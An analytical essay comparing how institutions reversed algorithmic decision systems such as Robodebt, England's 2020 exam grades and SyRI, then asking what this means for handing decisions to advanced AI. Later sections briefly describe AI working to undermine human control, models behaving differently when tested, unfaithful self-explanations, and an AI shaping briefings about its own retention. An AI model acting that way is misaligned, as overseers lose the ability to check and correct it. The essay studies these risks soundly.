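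Owners who chose to stop using an algorithm could do so quickly. An American eating-disorder charity shut down its chatbot two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. Oregon decided to drop a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after a critical news story, although the pilot had been running for four years. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case, and more than $40,000 on experts, before the state settled. But disputes usually get that far only if owners refuse to give way, so their resistance explains some of the delay.

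Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, compared systems from a public database of AI incidents with systems that practitioners described in a survey. They found 91 abandoned systems in the database, 85 percent of which were abandoned after deployment. Ethical concerns, mostly about bias or privacy, contributed to the decision in 81 of the 91 cases, and a shortage of money, skills or computing power contributed in only four.

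The 12 abandoned systems in the survey look quite different from the cases in public records. At least nine never went into use. Development problems, such as poor data or weak results, contributed to 11 of the 12 abandonments, organisational problems, such as changing priorities, to eight, and ethical concerns to three. One team wanted to identify high-risk fishing operations but struggled to get reliable records of which vessels had offended. Twelve volunteered examples cannot show how common each cause is, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that public records exaggerate the role of ethical objections.

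### What the samples leave out

Studies like these can count only the endings that somebody noticed. Suppose governments drop 100 algorithms, 20 after press coverage and 80 quietly. If researchers find all 20 publicised cases and five of the quiet ones, the press will seem to have played a part in 80 percent of the endings, although the true figure is 20 percent.

Britain's government dropped six AI prototypes for its welfare system, including tools for jobcentres and disability benefits, after problems with reliability, testing and scaling. The systems in Chappidi and Singh's survey had similar problems. The welfare department's annual report had presented two of the prototypes as successes. According to Tech Monitor, the cancellations came out only because The Guardian made freedom of information requests.

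Samples of cancelled systems also leave out the systems that survived. Redden and colleagues found ten court challenges, of which eight succeeded. That rate probably overstates claimants' chances, because a failed challenge normally leaves the algorithm running and therefore outside the sample. *The Fall of an Algorithm* does better by including 16 systems that survived, but it selected its 40 campaigns partly for how much public information was available.

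Coding dozens of cases from short summaries can also introduce mistakes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* says the Dutch court ruled on an algorithm that falsely accused thousands of people of benefits fraud. This seems to merge SyRI, the system the court struck down, with the childcare benefits scandal.

### The seven cases side by side

The table shows how long each handover lasted and how it ended, if it did. The Dutch rows cover SyRI and Amsterdam's Smart Check, and the American courts have one row for Kentucky and one for California.

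| Case | Time before reversal | Trigger | Who decided | What replaced the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ ranking, United States | No reversal since 1986, but much more skipping from 2020 | Pressure to place more organs faster | Procurement staff | Hospitals' choice of patient, until closer oversight in 2025 partly restored the ranking |
| Liver score, United Kingdom | No reversal since 2018 | Criticism over age and cancer, then a review in 2025 | NHS Blood and Transplant | Nothing yet; the review recommended a score based on need |
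| School lottery, Chile | About 8 years | Budget negotiations | Government and Congress | A formula based on identity numbers |
| University lottery, France | About 9 years after the platform began | Too few places, a new government and the data regulator's order | Government and parliament | Rankings by university staff |
| Exam grades, England | 4 days | Protests, pressure from MPs and Scotland's reversal | Education secretary and exam regulator | The higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one |
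| Robodebt, Australia | 4 years and 4 months | Federal Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | Government | A requirement for evidence beyond averaged income |
| SyRI, Netherlands | About 6 years | Lawsuit by civil rights groups | The Hague District Court | Agencies' own checks |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Less than a year | Poor results in the pilot | Alderman for social affairs | Caseworkers' judgement |
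| Pretrial scores, Kentucky | No reversal since 1976, but judges soon drifted back to money bail after the 2011 law | Judges' old habits | Individual judges | Judges' own decisions, case by case |
| Pretrial scores, California | The law never took effect | Referendum that the bail industry forced | Voters | Money bail, which stayed |

There are too few cases to measure how much any one factor matters, but they can show that a factor is not enough by itself or that a reversal can happen without it.

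### Losers who find out together

The contrast between England and Australia is the best evidence that institutions withdraw algorithms quickly when many people are harmed at the same time. English pupils all received their exam results on one morning. Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more people, but its letters went out over more than four years, and each person had to deal with the department alone.

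Chile is an exception, because families there also get their results in large batches, but the lottery had stayed in place through several such rounds. In the round for 2025, about 123,000 applicants got none of the schools on their list.

Pupils in England could compare their result with a better one that already existed. Leah's teacher had given her a D and the model gave her a failing grade, so she knew which grade she wanted back, and the exam board had it on file. A Chilean family who lost in the draw could not know which school another method would have given them. People who lose together seem to have the most power to force a reversal when they can point to a specific result they would have had without the algorithm.

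### Groups with political weight

California's bail companies and Amsterdam's Participation Council both objected before the algorithms were in full use. Only the bail companies could force a halt, which they did by gathering enough signatures to suspend the 2018 law. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check despite the council's objections.

Smart Check ended because the alderman would not defend the pilot's results, so pressure from an organised group was not necessary for a reversal. Such pressure was also not sufficient in Australia, where welfare organisations and a Senate committee had criticised Robodebt by 2017 without stopping the income averaging.

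Groups without much money have sometimes succeeded by getting an official body to investigate. Redden and colleagues describe how the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, researched two predictive policing programmes and called on the police department's inspector general to review them. The review found a range of problems. The police suspended one programme in 2019, after about eight years of use, and the other in 2020, after about eleven.

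### Rules simple enough to attack

The lottery was an easy target in France because anyone can understand a lottery. Many university committees then used spreadsheets whose weights outsiders could not see, and these have lasted longer than the lottery did once it became a political issue.

Critics seem to need a clear view of an algorithm's results more than they need a simple rule. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to check on a phone, yet it lasted for years, while the far more complicated English grading model lasted four days. Robodebt's letters did not mention the averaging, whereas pupils in England could see that their grades had dropped without following the formula.

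### Courts

Individual claimants won tribunal cases against Robodebt's income averaging for years without ending the practice, but two Federal Court cases ended it within a year. The claimants' legal argument had changed little, but the Federal Court had the authority to make its ruling apply to everyone.

A powerful court can also keep a harmful rule in place. The Dutch Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing childcare repayments for years, but a lower court in The Hague struck down SyRI at the first challenge. Well-prepared organisations had asked the Hague court to review the whole system, while the Council of State reviewed one family's case at a time.

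England's government reversed its policy before any judge had ruled. But campaigners were already preparing lawsuits, and the prospect of losing in court may have added to the pressure.

### A fallback

England could issue new grades within days because schools had already submitted their own. American organ allocation has no such fallback, so when patients on the waiting list were skipped, federal officials enforced the list rather than replacing it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes how officials scrambled to build a new process, for example by training human assessors, after courts rejected algorithms that decided who qualified for care. It recommends that an algorithm's owners budget for a fallback in advance.

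An institution may keep using an algorithm even when it has a good fallback. British transplant centres managed without the liver score during the first wave of Covid-19, but the health service went back to it afterwards.

Institutions can stop using some algorithms without replacing them. A welfare agency can drop a fraud score and investigate fewer people, whereas pupils need grades by the time universities fill their places, and a donated liver has to go to someone within hours. When the Hague court ended SyRI, no claimant was left waiting for a decision.

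### What the owner stood to lose

The government's reliance on the savings from Robodebt explains why the scheme lasted so long after newspapers exposed it in January 2017 better than any of the five explanations does. Ending it would have meant finding the money elsewhere and admitting that earlier debts were wrong. The Dutch fraud operation also had to recover enough to pay for itself. *The Fall of an Algorithm* lists the owner's reason for adopting an algorithm as one factor in how long it survives.

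In England, the government had nothing to gain by keeping the grading model. The model was supposed to protect confidence in grades, but after results day it was reducing that confidence. The GCSE results were also due within the week. In Amsterdam, the alderman only had to give up a pilot.

This explanation is also incomplete. Chile's government earned nothing from the lottery but kept it for years, perhaps because the main alternative was to let schools select pupils again.

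### What reversal cost

Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on Smart Check, including consultants, and had scored fewer than 1,600 real applications when it stopped. Australia's refunds and two Robodebt settlements total about 1.33 billion Australian dollars, and the last payments are due in July 2028, more than eight years after the income averaging ended. In the Netherlands, 42,000 parents had come forward by autumn 2021. If all of them qualified for the minimum payment of €30,000, those payments alone would total €1.26 billion.

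Most of this money pays for harm the schemes did while they were running, so treating it as a reason not to reverse them would be misleading. Delay made the bills larger: if the Australian government had dropped averaging when the first stories appeared, it would have had far fewer debts to refund.

Australia and the Netherlands are unusual in having paid so many people. *The Fall of an Algorithm* found that most owners of the algorithms it studied paid no compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

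Contracts can add to the cost. Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system, which wrongly cut off thousands of people from food stamps, health cover and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the company still expected the state to honour the contract, and that the state and the company fought a long, expensive court battle.

A reversal in one place may leave the product on sale elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing program, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology firm later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the owner had only paused the system, moved it to another city or brought it back with a feature removed.

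### Who gained when people decided again

American organ staff never had permission to replace the ranking, but the cases in which they skipped patients are the clearest evidence of who benefits when people choose again. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* compares pairs of kidneys from the same donor, where one kidney was allocated in list order and the other out of order. The out-of-order recipients had a median position of 462 on the list, compared with 9 for the in-order recipients. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, the out-of-order group had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for the in-order group. Out-of-order recipients were also more likely to have a college degree (29.9 percent compared with 25.5 percent).

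The transplant network asked a group of doctors and researchers to study skipping, and they found no evidence that it reduced waste, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Saving many organs might have made these gains for better-off patients tolerable. Federal officials ordered closer oversight after seeing a summary of the Times's findings, though they had already questioned the network about skipping the year before.

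England's exam results moved in the same direction in 2021. Private schools' lead in top grades was wider under teachers' assessments than it had been under the model, although unequal teaching during the school closures probably explains part of the increase.

Human discretion does not always favour people with more money or status. When Amsterdam let its caseworkers decide whom to investigate again, it went back to a process in which Dutch applicants were more likely than foreigners to be investigated needlessly.

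## What the cases suggest about ceding decisions to advanced AI

The algorithms in the seven cases each did one narrow job. Robodebt's algorithm divided a year's pay by 26 but could not read Ms H's bank statements or ask her when she had left her job. Current AI systems can do both, and can also write the decision letter and answer the complaint. Albania's government, the American Medicare programme and the AI companies have begun to give such systems a part in decisions, though it is often hard to tell how large a part.

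### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet to oversee all public procurement. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The appointment fits Porter's argument about distrust, since a machine that cannot take bribes appeals most where people think officials take them.

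The promise soon became more modest. Diella's first address to parliament described the system as a help to people, not a replacement for them (Fortune, 2025). In the government press release *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), Rama presents a new procurement system in which people will still make the decisions. Diella would gather a company's documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise steps such as drafting specifications and evaluating bids. Rama said the government was now ready to start building the system.

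Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they have charged its director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The suspect contracts do not cover Diella's development, and nobody has yet been indicted. But the investigation points to a weakness in the original idea, because even if nobody can bribe Diella, someone could bribe the people who maintain it or decide which bids it sees.

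### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare seldom requires *prior authorisation*, or approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a trial called WISeR. Patients in six states now need prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, and private companies use AI to help review the requests. The trial could affect nearly 6.5 million people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

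Under WISeR, a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies earn a share of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim. The Dutch fraud operation had a similar reason to be strict because it had to recover its own costs. GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

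The trial started badly. In February CMS found that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had not sent any letters. Urgent approvals took 15 to 20 days instead of one, according to figures from the University of Washington's medical system published by Senator Cantwell's office. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as full of red tape, while officials defended prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

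The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) describes the records as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the letters between CMS and the companies, which do not establish that anyone lost needed care. Two of the companies blamed a rushed start.

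Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that, in early figures from Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved initially and 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, or about 58 percent, so they were clearly not just signing off on the first stage's results. But holding up so many acceptable requests causes a good deal of delay. The figures cover a short period in one state, and the public knows too little about the companies' technology to tell how many of the initial refusals came from AI and how many from missing paperwork.

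WISeR's opponents have tried to end it through Congress. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary law that expires on 11 December. CMS has made one concession, delaying the requirement for two procedures.

### AI companies and their own research

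AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of those companies, notes that four years earlier the models could barely write a coherent line. The companies also use *AI agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to run experiments. Programmers can usually test whether code works, but checking whether an agent has chosen the right experiment is much harder. A company that hands over that choice lets AI influence what the next AI will be like.

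*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another experienced researcher. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have been little better than chance.

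The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful results. Still, its findings are a reason for caution about automating safety research, a popular strategy for dealing with the risks of more powerful AI. Baig and colleagues explain that this strategy depends on models doing well at tasks whose results are hard to verify.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced a small restriction on Anthropic's own use of AI. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful).

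### How people could give control away

Discussions of AI risk often concern a system that escapes its developers' control or turns against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that needs no such event. People could lose control through a long series of handovers, each of which somebody with the authority to do so approved for a sensible reason. The argument has six steps:

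1. Governments, economies and cultures serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
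5. The systems affect one another. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for laws that favour more of it.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people may eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, or even to secure what they need to survive.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has to keep them reasonably productive and willing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position, and AI police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

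Competition pushes institutions to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues think that if people noticed this and used one institution to correct another, they could move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would protect people from unemployment but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

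The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related danger called *passive loss of control*, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them. They stop either because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, or because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. The report distinguishes this from *active* loss of control, in which an AI system itself works to undermine human control. The concern about passive loss of control draws partly on research into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

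No single system or decision causes the loss, so it is hard to say where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen after AI is in use, by managing how society adopts it and making sure that people's needs are met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. A financial crisis, a war or a public backlash could interrupt that progress.

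### The case that institutions keep control

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the British liver score, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect a much less dramatic change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge of it. They argue that a better model makes little difference until someone turns it into a product and organisations change their routines, training and rules. According to Prospect's summary, they expect this to take decades, not months, in most fields.

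Safety is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. They argue that such failures will make institutions careful with consequential decisions. But the example is also evidence against this, because hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the software before outside researchers published their evaluation in 2021.

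Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what an AI system can do from what people allow it to do. They expect many jobs to shift towards instructing and supervising AI, with the help of audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. In a later statement, quoted in the forum reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future.

### How well each view fits the cases

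The cases partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. The American kidney committee spent about ten years on one set of rules, England still does not let AI mark exams alone, and Albania's government has only now announced that it is ready to build the system Diella is supposed to supervise. But Australian officials suggested Robodebt in 2014 and were sending 20,000 letters a week by September 2016, and AI companies went from almost no AI-written code to mostly AI-written code in four years. Adoption can be quick when an organisation wants the savings or the speed badly enough and nobody can make it wait.

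Institutions were also slow to take decisions back. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt on any day of its four years, so legally they never lost control of it. That made no difference to Mia, who had a false debt of $5,850. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions will keep the formal power to take decisions back, but the cases give less reason to expect them to use it promptly.

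Robodebt also supports the claim that human participation protects people in ways no rule mentions. Nobody designed the conversation with a compliance officer as a safeguard, but it worked as one until the website replaced it. The American staff who allocated organs are a counterexample, because they used their discretion in ways that favoured patients who were already better off. Human involvement keeps a system responsive to somebody, but not necessarily to the people who depend on it.

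The cases give mixed support to the fear that officials will trust machines too much. Kentucky's judges soon went back to setting money bail regardless of risk level, and surgeons refused organs offered to them under the ranking. Both groups had high status and legal discretion. Passive loss of control seems more likely among hurried, junior staff who would have to justify every departure from the output. These staff make a large share of welfare and immigration decisions.

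The cases provide very little evidence about competition. Centrelink had no rival, and Ofqual was not at risk of losing England's exams to another country if it moved too slowly. The closest parallel is the American organ procurement organisations, whose staff skipped the ranking more and more often after regulators moved to grade the organisations. Competitive pressure favours whichever method does better on the measure, and in that case the method was human discretion. If AI had been the faster way to place a kidney, the same pressure would probably have led staff to use it, regardless of the rules.

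In all seven cases, the courts, newspapers and voters who might object were human and did not rely on the algorithm in question. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which courts, newspapers and voters come to rely on AI too. Each of the seven cases reformed only a single decision, so together they neither confirm nor refute that claim.

### Would the conditions for reversal survive?

Institutions took decisions back most readily when people could see the harm, outsiders could examine the rule or its results, someone could make the decision another way, and an authority outside the system could order a change. More capable AI would affect each condition differently.

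Harm may become harder to see because the AI is usually right. Leah knew what she had lost because her teacher's grade was on file. An AI examiner might instead have interviewed her, read two years of her coursework and written three careful pages on why she failed. If that decision were wrong, she would have trouble proving it, particularly on a question where experts disagree, as the safety researchers did in about a quarter of cases. On the other hand, if several agencies use the same model, a single flaw could harm people in housing, tax and welfare at once, and people harmed by the same flaw are easier to organise.

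Once people knew about Robodebt's averaging, they could check it with a calculator. Nobody can extract a decision rule from a large AI model and check it that way, but outsiders can still test the model's results. A tester could submit the same benefit claim under two different names, much as journalists changed one input at a time in Rotterdam's model. The method works only if the tester has access to the model and the model behaves the same way during tests as in real use.

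Fallbacks are probably the most vulnerable of the four. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, possibly well before AI does the job properly. Skills can also fade in people who still have the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell within a few months, from 28.4 percent before the AI arrived to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall.

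When one AI system does many jobs, a fallback for any single decision is not enough. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check without affecting anything else. If the same system had also been answering claimants' questions, calculating their payments and processing their complaints, the alderman would have had to replace it in all of those jobs or keep trusting it with the others after it had failed at one.

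Outside authorities look more robust for now. The WISeR trial is less than a year old, and already GAO has ruled on its legal status, a lawsuit has produced about a thousand pages of records, and CMS has threatened to withhold pay from one company. These actions have not ended WISeR, but they came much faster than the equivalent scrutiny of Robodebt. An authority could become less independent if its staff relied on AI to understand the systems they were judging. A court that asked one model whether another had treated a claimant lawfully would need some way to know that the two were not prone to the same errors.

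The older algorithms also stayed much the same for years, which gave critics time to understand them. AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time an auditor has finished examining one version, the agency may be using another. None of the older algorithms could produce arguments for keeping it in use. An AI system that drafts briefings for the minister deciding whether to keep it has some influence over the decision, even if it has no aim of its own.

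### What capable AI could do better

Capable AI could also have prevented some of the worst harm in these cases. The Australian department stopped checking employers' records because officers' time was expensive. An AI caseworker could have asked Mia which months she had worked and read her payslips, and done the same for everyone else whose records did not match. To comply with the law, the government would still have had to be willing to pay for the checks and accept that many of the debts did not exist.

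AI could also explain decisions better. Health service staff told Sarah Meredith that she would not understand the liver score. A current AI model could explain it at whatever level she liked and work out how her score would change if she were 60. AI could also look for errors before a system goes live. The liver score had been in use for five years before outside researchers exposed its mistake about cancer. AI could test such a score in an afternoon by changing one fact at a time about thousands of simulated patients.

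An explanation is useful only if it gives the real reasons, and a model's account of its own decision may not. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models with sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and justified wrong answers with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but the problem remains for anyone contesting a decision. Meredith could check an explanation of the liver score against a published formula, but there may be nothing comparable for a decision that an AI model reached by its own reasoning.

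AI could hear far more appeals than people can. In August 2020 it could have read 28,000 appeals overnight, although without exam papers it would have had little evidence for judging them. But a model that reviews its own decisions is likely to repeat its mistakes. A different model would help somewhat, and a person with the power to change the result would help more, at least where the two models disagree.

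### Keeping a handover reversible

Kulveit and colleagues list many possible measures, such as tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and requiring that people can understand AI's outputs. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. For a single institution, the more practical aim is to make each handover easy to undo. There is little direct evidence on how to do that with advanced AI, but the older cases and a few experiences elsewhere give some guidance.

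An *expiry date* ends the handover unless someone decides to renew it, so supporters have to make the case again. WISeR is set to expire after six years, on 31 December 2031. Robodebt did its damage in less than five years, so an expiry date like WISeR's would have come too late to stop it. Renewal can also become routine. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until 2020. An expiry date would probably work better if the law specified in advance what evidence a renewal required, and if someone other than the system's owner collected it.

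*Maintained human capacity* means people go on making some of the decisions. British liver centres have the best record here, because they never stopped choosing some recipients themselves and were able to take over during the pandemic. An agency could do something similar by giving a random sample of cases to staff who do not see the AI's answer. This would keep their skills in use and show whether the AI was still doing better than they were.

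The cost of a human fallback depends on what the agency wants it to do. Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year and a person needs an hour for each. It would need about three full-time employees to decide 5 percent of the claims, and about sixty to decide all of them if it had to switch the AI off. Three people can preserve the knowledge of how to decide a claim and train others, but they cannot handle all the claims, so the agency would also need a plan for who waits and who gets paid in the meantime. If the AI is more accurate, the arrangement also raises an ethical problem, because the people whose claims go to staff get worse decisions. They should at least be able to ask for the AI's assessment on appeal.

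With *staged authority*, an institution gives AI more power only as it passes tests. The hostel charity might first have its AI rank applicants without showing anyone the list, then show the list to the manager, then let the AI fill two of the ten beds. Amsterdam's experience is good evidence for including a stage with real cases, because Smart Check did well in internal tests but disappointed in the live pilot. The institution also needs a way to reduce the AI's authority. The charity should decide beforehand what result would return the two beds to the manager, because once the AI is filling them, she may be busy with other work and everyone will have an excuse to wait for the next version.

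Anthropic's 14-day wait is a simple form of staged authority. Two weeks is long enough to run tests already prepared, but probably too short to discover problems that build up over months of use. The company also set the rule itself and can drop it. An AI company that waits may fall behind its competitors, whereas a welfare agency that moved this carefully would lose some savings but has no competitors. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more people lose by keeping to a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. A longer wait would therefore be much easier to keep if a law or an agreement bound the company's rivals too.
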